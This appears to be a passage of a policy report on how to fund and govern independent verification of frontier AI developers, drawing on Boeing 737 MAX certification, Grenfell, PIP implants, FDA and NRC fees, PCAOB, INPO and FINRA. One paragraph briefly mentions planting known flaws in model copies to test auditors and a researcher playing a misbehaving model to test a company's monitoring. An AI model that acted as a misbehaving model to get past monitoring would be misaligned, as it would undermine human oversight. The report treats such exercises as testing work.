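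AI examiners also lack a measurable standard like a legal limit on smoke. The engineering colleges used the same methods as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap between their readings pointed to dishonesty. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Two honest experts could disagree widely, as Jones's estimates of how much to spend on AI risk suggest, so a second opinion that differed from the IVO's would be weak evidence of dishonesty. Researchers can compare bond ratings with later defaults, but catastrophes will probably be too rare to judge an IVO's record the same way.

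Some parts of the work are easier to check. A second team can repeat a hacking test on the same version of a model, or confirm that a developer runs the monitoring it describes. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. Government testers could similarly hide a known flaw in a copy of a model and pay a bonus to IVOs that find it. A METR researcher did something similar by playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, but this tested the company's monitoring, not an auditor. Doing well would show that an IVO can find the kinds of flaws testers know how to plant, which may not include the most dangerous ones.

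### Other ways to choose and pay

Congress could keep licensed, competing IVOs but have the Commerce Department assign them to developers, who would pay a set fee into a common fund. The cost should not be an obstacle. A fee of $5 million a year, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimates for their higher levels of audit, would be about 0.15% of AI spending for even the smallest developer covered by the IVO rules.

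Yearly reassignment would waste much of what each IVO had learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, and three years might be a reasonable compromise. Developers might also object to an IVO that works for a rival, so the department would need to let them reject an IVO for a genuine security reason but not for being strict.

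Federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term contracts, are another possibility. RAND and MITRE, both non-profits, run several of them. Developers would neither choose nor pay these centres, and many already have secure buildings and staff with clearances. However, they depend on the agencies that fund them, and an administration that stopped CAISI from publishing its findings could put similar pressure on a contractor. Giving one centre the whole job would also lose the variety of methods that supporters of IVOs want.

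They may be better suited to re-checking a sample of the IVOs' work. The engineering colleges that did this in Gujarat held a different class of licence from the auditors they checked, so they could not compete for the plants' business and had no reason to please them.

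## What happened when governments handed safety checks to private bodies?

If the FRONTIER Act became law, private assessors would examine the largest AI developers, and government staff would mostly supervise the assessors. This is a form of delegation, in which a government hands official checks to private bodies or to the regulated firm itself. Governments have delegated checks on aircraft, buildings and medical devices for decades, and failures in each field have led to detailed investigations. Conflicts of interest like those of paid auditors contributed to the failures in all three fields, but they don't explain everything that went wrong.

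### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it has relied on manufacturers' staff for some of the work for more than 50 years. The FAA used to appoint them individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a system that lets companies such as Boeing run their own certification units and manage the employees who act for the FAA. The companies were supposed to handle familiar, low-risk designs while FAA engineers concentrated on new or safety-critical ones.

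The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this division of work failed. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing documents and other official reviews. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks.

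The tasks that moved to Boeing included safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about several problems with the MCAS software. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed, although Boeing disputes the committee's account of the meeting.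 In 2016 another of these employees raised the danger that the software would activate repeatedly. Neither that concern nor the simulator result reached the FAA. In some cases no rule required the employees to pass on what they knew.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed to remove mention of the software from the pilots' manual.

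In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a similar crash killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's employees were poorly placed to act for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's managers also stood between them and the FAA's engineers. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees. Aviation authorities from several countries said in a review that the office's engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved in the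 work.

More engineers might not have been enough, because FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

### What Congress changed and what it kept

Before the crashes, Congress had been pushing for more delegation. In October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law directing the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions the agency had agreed with a manufacturer. The law came too late to have affected the MAX's approval. Congress repealed the instruction in December 2020, according to notes on the US Code published by CustomsMobile.

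The 2020 law kept the basic system, Flying (2021) reported, but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it and appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* lists later changes that directly address what went wrong over MCAS. Manufacturers must disclose all new systems in a single document at the start of certification and investigate any interference with the employees who act for the FAA. Those employees can speak to the agency's officials at any time.

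These reforms reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in February 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. The panel found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against certification staff, but that managers could still retaliate through staff members' pay and their ranking for temporary lay-offs.

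In January 2024 a panel flew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had failed to refit the bolts that held it. The FAA had been issuing the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX itself since 2019, so government inspectors had cleared this aircraft. They were no more able than Boeing's staff to see missing bolts behind a finished wall. In August 2023, FAA officials had asked their superiors to let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document that cites the Transportation Department's inspector general.

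After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. The limit had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

The FAA then tried returning part of the final check to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the government issued certificates in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would let its inspectors spend more time on the production process. The FAA (2026) reported that the two sides reached comparable findings, and Boeing took over all the certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. Few delegated systems get such a direct comparison. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and similar findings can't reveal a fault that both sides missed. The change also applies only to individual aircraft and, as Airways notes, doesn't put Boeing in charge of approving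 the designs, which is where the MCAS failure occurred.

### Grenfell Tower and a privatised laboratory

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The tower's new cladding contained a plastic that burned fiercely. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry blamed decades of government failure, a slapdash construction industry and dishonest manufacturers, according to Building's *Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*.

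The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was the UK government's laboratory for testing building materials and studying fires until the government privatised it in 1997. It then depended on paying clients, including manufacturers that wanted their products to pass. In 2014 Celotex, which made most of the insulation later used on Grenfell Tower, got a wall system through a BRE fire test with the help of hidden fire-resistant boards. BRE's test report didn't mention the boards. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that BRE had let commercial interests weaken its standards and left itself open to manipulation.

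The inquiry dated BRE's poor work on external walls from 1991, when the government still owned it, so privatisation can't be the whole explanation. The government also missed one of the most serious warnings. In 2001 BRE ran a large test for the government, and panels with the same kind of plastic core as Grenfell's burned violently. The government neither published the result nor tightened its rules.

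After the sale, the government department in charge of building rules also asked BRE for a narrower range of fire-safety advice. According to the inquiry, this deprived the department of much of the laboratory's experience. One official in the department looked after the fire-safety guidance with so little supervision that he failed to tell his superiors about serious risks. The government could still have bought good advice, but it had few people who knew what to ask.

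From the 1980s, builders in England could also choose to have their work inspected by a private inspector instead of the local council. The Grenfell inquiry found that private inspectors' need to win and keep customers conflicted with their duty to the public. Councils had a similar conflict because they competed for the same work. At Grenfell, the inspector worked for the council, whose building-control department failed to make sure that the cladding met the rules, so a ban on private inspectors would not have prevented the fire.

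The government has since taken back part of the work. In October 2023, a public Building Safety Regulator took over building control for residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, so their builders can no longer choose an inspector. But the regulator had too few specialists. It was supposed to decide applications for new blocks within 12 weeks, and in 2025 many took more than six months. Builders had to leave sites idle, and safety repairs to existing blocks were delayed too.

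The inquiry also wanted a single construction regulator that would test and certify products. The Construction Index described this as a call to replace private certification with state certification. In February 2025 the government agreed to a single regulator but declined to let it test and certify products, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a product might be reluctant to admit later that it was dangerous.

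### Breast implants and Europe's certifiers

The European Union relies on private certifiers, called notified bodies, to check all but the simplest medical devices. National governments license them, and manufacturers choose and pay them. A certificate from any of them lets a manufacturer sell throughout the EU, so small countries don't need a specialist for every type of device.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants, then secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported frequent ruptures, inspectors from the French regulator found the silicone at the factory. By then roughly 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. A British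 review found the implants about twice as likely to rupture as others.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law at the time didn't generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. PIP's purchase records might have exposed the fraud by showing that it bought too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, and French courts disagreed about whether the certifier had been negligent.

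New EU rules took effect in May 2021. They require surprise visits at least once every five years and more evidence that devices are safe, and they made every certifier apply for a new licence. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

A shortage of certifiers then became the main problem. About 20 had licences under the new rules when they took effect, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found to be unsafe, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others.

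The EU raised the standard for certifiers before enough of them could meet it, and no public agency could take over the work. A government in that position finds it hard to enforce its own rules.

### Separating the causes

The table sets out how three possible causes appeared in each case.

| Case | Conflict of interest | Expertise inside government | Checks on the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing paid and managed the employees acting for the FAA | FAA had specialists, but they knew too little about MCAS | FAA's reviews of delegated work often dealt with paperwork errors |
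| Grenfell | Manufacturers paid for tests; inspectors competed for builders' fees | One poorly supervised official looked after the fire guidance | The national accreditation body missed faults in testing and certification firms |
| PIP implants | PIP chose and paid its certifier | French inspectors recognised the fraud once they visited | Standards for certifiers varied between countries, and surprise visits were optional |

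Every case involved a conflict of interest, but its importance varied. At Boeing, some employees acting for the FAA noticed dangers and raised them with colleagues. They needed protection from their managers and a duty to tell the FAA. PIP deceived its certifier, but an examiner with no commercial tie to the company might also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and read only the files PIP prepared. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence about conflicts of interest because it had a comparison group.

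Agencies lose expertise more slowly. An agency delegates because it has too few specialists, and the specialists it has then do less of the technical work. After some years they may struggle to tell a good safety analysis from a bad one. The international review of the MAX linked the FAA engineers' limited insight to their lack of involvement. The agency can also become less attractive to good engineers, who may prefer designing and testing aircraft to reviewing other people's documents.

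Failure to check the private bodies' work looks like the cheapest of these problems to fix. Surprise visits and repeating a sample of tests cost far less than taking back all the safety checks. But supervisors need enough expertise to know, for example, that a new piece of flight software matters more than a missing signature. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to decide how many staff it needed for supervision or to direct them towards the greatest risks.

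### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities around the world use manufacturers' employees for safety checks because they know their own products in detail, and a regulator would need years to build the same knowledge. To replace each of the 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work, the FAA would have needed an office more than 30 times as large, and it would have had to compete with Boeing and its suppliers for engineers.

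Flying also stayed extremely safe. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. If company employees had routinely approved dangerous designs, more American passengers would probably have died.

That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also reflects good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. It counts only deaths on American airlines, so it leaves out the Lion Air crash in the same period, which involved an aircraft the FAA had approved. The accident rate is also slow to show that certification has got worse, since a design flaw can remain hidden until an unlucky combination of events. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

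Inquiries into disasters have the opposite weakness, because they cover only cases where something went wrong. Suppose private bodies carry out 90% of the checks in an industry, government staff carry out the rest, and both are equally reliable. About 90% of the failures will then involve a private check, and a reader of the inquiries could easily conclude that delegation caused them. To learn whether delegation raises the risk, researchers would need to compare how often delegated and government checks fail on similar products.

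Investigators also judge decisions in hindsight. An email about a faulty sensor stands out after two crashes, but the engineer who received it may have had hundreds of other warnings to consider, most of them about problems that never caused an accident. Inquiries can reliably establish who knew what and where information stopped being passed on, but they are much less reliable at showing how often the same arrangement succeeds or whether a different one would have done better.

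### What a government needs to keep in house

A government that delegates safety checks still needs enough specialists to do some of the hardest ones itself. Doing these checks keeps the specialists' skills current and lets them recognise a new danger that the private body has described as routine. The FAA's plan to have its own engineers check new and safety-critical systems was sensible, but it failed on the 737 MAX partly because the agency handed over work it had originally kept.

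Officials also need their own sources of information. They should be able to speak to the people doing the checks without going through a manager, and hear promptly when a product changes after they have reviewed it. They need money for independent tests, and should normally publish the results. The British government paid for the 2001 cladding test and owned the finding, so it could have published it for builders across the country to use.

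When governments delegate safety checks, the hardest thing to keep is enough staff to take the work back. The FAA could stop Boeing from issuing final certificates in 2019 because it had inspectors who could issue them instead. The EU had no such staff in reserve when its certifiers ran short. A government's threat to revoke a private examiner's licence is credible only if the government can cover the loss of that examiner. It doesn't need to be able to replace every examiner at once.

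None of this helps much if senior officials ignore their own experts. The Grenfell inquiry recommended a chief construction adviser with enough budget and staff to advise the whole government. The adviser would be more useful if the advice were public, because ministers would then have to explain any decision to reject it.

The US government has less expertise to lose in AI than the FAA had in aviation, and the risk is that it never builds enough. Private assessors would also compete with it for specialists. CAISSI could afford about 33 people for all its tasks in 2026. The FAA had 45 supervising one manufacturer, and outside reviewers still doubted that this was enough. The Commerce Department would need many more staff before it could repeat a disputed test or judge whether an assessor's methods were obsolete. Congress should fund those posts before the first licences take effect, because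 the experience of Britain's building regulator suggests that hiring specialists afterwards could take years.

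## Can industry pay for oversight without controlling it?

Congress has been slow to fund the government specialists who would supervise private assessors. Regulators in several other industries charge the companies they oversee. If the charge is compulsory, a company that dislikes the result can't take its money elsewhere, as a factory can when it pays its own auditor. Companies can still gain influence by bargaining over what the charge pays for, or by lobbying the politicians who control the regulator's budget.

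### Faster drug reviews, with deadlines attached

Until 1992, taxpayers alone paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge drug makers. The fee for each application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors. Fees now supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of the funding for its work on human medicines.

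The agency hired more reviewers, and the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of the new law. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001, a similar drop of about two-fifths. The share of drugs eventually approved also rose, from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. Companies may have submitted better applications, or reviewers may have become more willing to approve them.

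In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines. Congress shortened the target for a standard review to 10 months in 1997 and kept a six-month target for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA writes a "commitment letter" listing what it will do for the money. In one recent letter, the FDA promised new kinds of meetings with companies and more than 200 extra staff, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. Drug makers can therefore bargain every five years over how their regulator works.

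In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard examined whether the deadlines had made medicines less safe. They looked at drugs the FDA had approved since 1993. Of the 97 approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14% later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216, the trade magazine MM+M reported.

Those percentages come to about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other, so a few errors in the data could change the result a lot. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter and his co-authors defended their finding. Reviewers may also take longer over difficult drugs, which would then have caused more problems even without a deadline. But Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 analysis. The evidence against the deadlines is worrying, though not conclusive.

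The 2008 paper is weaker evidence against fees than against deadlines. In a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, it argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews efficient without the added risk, and fees are one way to pay for the staff. But fees without deadlines could be politically difficult, because drug makers accepted the charge partly in the expectation of quicker decisions and might have fought it otherwise.

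Fees can also tempt a legislature to stop paying its own share. Congress guarded against this by letting the FDA collect drug fees only if its appropriation stays above a set level.

### Hourly bills for nuclear companies

Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to recover nearly all of its costs from the industry, apart from certain activities that taxpayers fund. The NRC bills companies roughly $300 for each hour its staff spend on their applications and inspections, and recovers the rest through annual fees on licence holders. It doesn't negotiate promises in exchange for these fees.

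This system makes the users of a service pay for it, but it has caused problems for both existing operators and newcomers. When old reactors closed, fewer companies were left to share the NRC's fixed costs, so in 2018 Congress capped the annual fee for each reactor. Companies with unfamiliar designs complained that they had to pay for the hours NRC staff spent learning about those designs, even though later applicants would benefit from what the staff learned. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

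Fees didn't make the NRC independent of the White House, either. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

### A levy for inspecting auditors

The frauds at Enron and WorldCom showed that accounting firms had been too easy on their clients. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body, to inspect the firms. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies, roughly in proportion to their market value. The accounting firms contribute little, and only two of the board's five members may be accountants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints the board and approves its budget.

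Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect accounting firms in their countries, which gave researchers a way to test whether the inspections work. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of US-listed companies in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat when pollution auditors' work was re-checked.

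The levy protected the PCAOB from the yearly struggle over appropriations but not from its political opponents. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's procedural adviser ruled that the provision didn't belong in such a bill. The PCAOB's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The board's 2026 budget was roughly $362 million, about 9% less than the year before, because the SEC approved a smaller levy, not because companies withheld money.

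### Why companies obey their own industry's inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and they pay for it. Teams that include engineers from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades but shows them to its members' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade.

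Those colleagues have money at stake. If an accident causes more damage than a plant's own $500 million of liability insurance can cover, federal law makes the owners of every other reactor contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. The utilities also jointly own an insurer that considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

Even so, INPO has needed the public regulator to give its advice weight. It had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives left in 1988.

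In other industries, insurers can press manufacturers to make safer products. Fire insurers paid for much of the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, and manufacturers later wanted its mark because insurers and city electrical inspectors looked for it. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which doesn't need manufacturers to cooperate because it buys the cars it crashes from dealers. In 2012 it introduced a harder test, in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier, and eight of the first 11 models tested received one of the two lowest ratings. Manufacturers strengthened later models because car buyers read the results.

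An AI tester could copy the IIHS by buying ordinary access to public chatbots, but it could not buy access to the models that developers use only internally. INPO's methods would also be hard to transfer, because no law makes one AI developer pay for another's disaster and most insurers have little data on the worst risks. The utilities also found it easier to cooperate, since they mostly served different regions and could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another.

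### Brokers who regulate brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and nearly all who deal with the public must belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The SEC approves its rules and can change them. AI companies and officials have proposed copying this arrangement more often than any other.

FINRA's history gives some reason for caution. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market and that dealers had undue influence over its work. The SEC ordered it to give more seats to people from outside the industry. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

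On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest permitted board would have seven industry governors and five public ones, plus the chief executive. FINRA points out that its predecessor sold the last of its stake in Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff decide whom to punish. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

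FINRA is right that the conflict of interest over Nasdaq is gone. But brokers still have an interest in lighter rules, and the proposed change would let them hold majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy as well as on the board. If the SEC approves it, brokers will have regained their board majority thirty years after they lost it because of a scandal. Congress could make a similar reversal harder at an AI oversight body by writing the composition of its board into law.

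### What a levy on AI developers would cost

IFP estimated that all the tasks assigned to the US testing centre would cost $84 million a year. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The estimated cost is 0.17% of that revenue, or about 15 hours' worth.

The true cost might be higher. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. At that rate, the roughly 149 technical staff in IFP's plan would cost about $149 million in pay alone, which is still only 0.3% of OpenAI's revenue. Developers could easily afford the levy, so the more important choice is how to divide it.

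Suppose three developers with yearly revenues of $50 billion, $5 billion and $200 million had to pay $84 million between them. The table compares three ways to charge them. In the last row, the developers need 20, 16 and 6 evaluations respectively.

| Charge | $50 billion developer | $5 billion developer | $200 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $28 million | 0.06% of revenue | 0.56% | 14% |
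| Equal share of revenue (0.15%) | $76 million | $7.6 million | $0.3 million |
| $2 million per evaluation | $40 million (0.08%) | $32 million (0.64%) | $12 million (6%) |

A flat fee is simple to collect, but it could put the smallest developer out of business. A revenue share avoids this, though officials would have to decide, for example, how much of Google's advertising income comes from AI. The largest developer would also pay about 90% of the total. This would be dangerous if that developer could threaten to stop paying, but much less so if the levy were a legal debt. To keep the overseer's income steady, the government could set the budget first and then divide it among the payers, as the PCAOB does.

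Charging for each evaluation links payment to work, but it gives developers a reason to call a new model a minor update and testers a reason to ask for more tests. It also would not require anyone to pay for shared standards, the part of the work that markets are least likely to supply. The NRC's combination of annual and hourly fees suggests a compromise, in which developers pay a share of revenue to fund standards and common tests, plus a smaller charge that covers part of the cost of examining each model.

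Thomas would collect the money one step earlier, from the companies that rent out computing power. They would pass the cost on to their customers, including anyone who runs a foreign or freely downloadable model on American servers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate, so neither the industry nor the overseer could push the budget to an extreme.

This would spread the cost more widely than a levy on developers, but it would charge people who use the same computers for weather forecasting or film effects. It also wouldn't fully separate the payers from the companies being examined, because Google both builds frontier models and rents out computing power.

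The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would fund the testing centre through both taxes and fees. It would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the centre could also charge fees to large developers and to the IVOs it licenses. It would be sensible to use the appropriation for standards and the fees for examinations, so that a dispute over fees would not stop all of the centre's work.

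### A self-regulator for AI

A self-regulatory organisation would go further than a levy by giving developers a part in writing the rules. In April, Thomas (2026) argued for one in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, on the grounds that competition stops any one company from keeping a costly safety promise, so the companies need rules that bind all of them at once.

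Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July. Developers would pay for a federally supervised standards body and would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, but it remained unclear who would fund it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, instead favoured a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

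In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, predicted in October that the government would implicitly allow six companies to form a self-regulatory organisation. The companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Their organisation would set safety specifications and standards for responding to incidents. A government task force would offer guidance and consider whether the organisation needed legislation to support it.

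Nguyen supports the idea but thinks nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves by their own definition. He would admit government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and healthcare companies that use frontier AI. If the organisation rejected their advice, they could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer. He attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and its independent board. Less than a month later, FINRA applied to end the public majority on its board.

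A voluntary group would lack FINRA's power, because a developer could leave it and keep selling its models. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, in October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but that promise is also voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

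Thomas's July design is much stricter. Every frontier developer would have to obey the organisation, and independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three. A government supervisor would approve each rule. It could also demand a new rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate, because Thomas expects that the organisation would otherwise write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. He also thinks members would support enforcement because each would want its rivals examined.

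That may work for a rule that costs one developer more than another. It is less likely to work for a rule that delays everybody's next model, because all the members would have a reason to weaken it. The supervisor would therefore still need enough expert staff to recognise a weak rule and replace it.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public regulator the same money and freedom, but doubts that it would let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Congress avoided this problem with the PCAOB by putting it outside the civil service and funding it through a compulsory levy, without letting accounting firms elect its board. A similar body for AI could pay well and borrow engineers from developers for technical committees, while keeping developers out of the final vote.

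### Do fees buy influence?

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes keeping all industry money out of the process that defines "safe" and "tested". Developers could instead pay for shared testing equipment, under multi-year agreements that also guarantee access to their internal models. The paper compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid the rating agencies.

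The comparison fits a voluntary payment better than a levy, because a listed company that pays the PCAOB's levy can't switch to another overseer. But the FDA's experience supports part of the argument, because companies that have to pay can still win concessions whenever the terms come up for renewal. A permanent levy with a formula set in law would give developers fewer chances to bargain than a fee that expires every five years.

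FDA reviewers have six or ten months to judge a drug, while Hassabis's plan would give testers at most 30 days with a model. If the model were released automatically on the thirtieth day, its developer could benefit from answering the testers' questions slowly. Testers should be able to extend the period when they find something serious or don't get the access they asked for. Developers could reasonably ask for a limit on extensions, since an overseer with no deadline can cause needless delay.

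The PCAOB's troubles came from political influence, not directly from the companies that paid for it. A minimum levy set in law would have made its budget harder to cut. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would approve the organisation's budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, so the legal minimum he proposes is important.

### Would a levy protect the largest developers?

In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) warns policymakers against locking in a system that benefits a few established AI companies at the public's expense. Fees in the drug and nuclear industries give some reason for this worry. A $2.4 million application fee burdens a start-up far more than a large drug maker, and the FDA can waive it for a small company's first application. Congress cut the NRC's hourly rates for similar reasons.

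A threshold can exempt most small companies from a levy. Thomas would start by covering developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, which only a handful of models on the market have reached. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by nearly the same figure, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026). A company that can afford that much computing can probably afford a levy of 0.15% of its revenue. Thomas notes that established developers would want to set the threshold to suit themselves, so he would let the supervisor set it.

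However, exemptions don't always help newcomers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the federal government's voluntary review process appeared to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The exclusion could help smaller developers catch up because they would face fewer obstacles. But some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model, and customers may prefer one that the government has reviewed. The exclusion would also apply to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry American officials.

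The cost of the audit may matter more than the levy. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a level 2 audit at $1 million or more. If each developer paid for its own, a $1 million audit would take 0.5% of the revenue of the $200 million company in the table, while a $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of the $50 billion company. A fund financed by a share of revenue could pay for both audits, and the smaller company would pay less than if it hired its own auditor.

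## What does software security show about shared infrastructure that nobody owns?

Software security is the closest existing comparison to AI safety infrastructure. Both are digital, cost little compared with their value, and benefit many people who never pay. Software security has relied on gifts, an industry fund, government contracts and sales to customers, so it offers evidence on several ways of paying. The two differ in how easily a government can identify who should pay. It knows who the AI developers are and can charge them a levy, but it has no similar list for shared security software. A bank that relies on a free encryption library owes its authors nothing, because anyone may copy the software.

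### Heartbleed and the money that followed

Open-source software is code that anyone can read, change and reuse. Websites and phones use one open-source library, OpenSSL, to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL's public code for two years and let attackers steal passwords and private encryption keys. Between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were open to attack (Walden, 2020, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*).

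Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, wrote in an essay reprinted by Zeus News that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and that its total income had never exceeded $1 million a year. He counted one full-time developer and wanted at least six. Walden counts none, perhaps because that developer earned a living from consulting.

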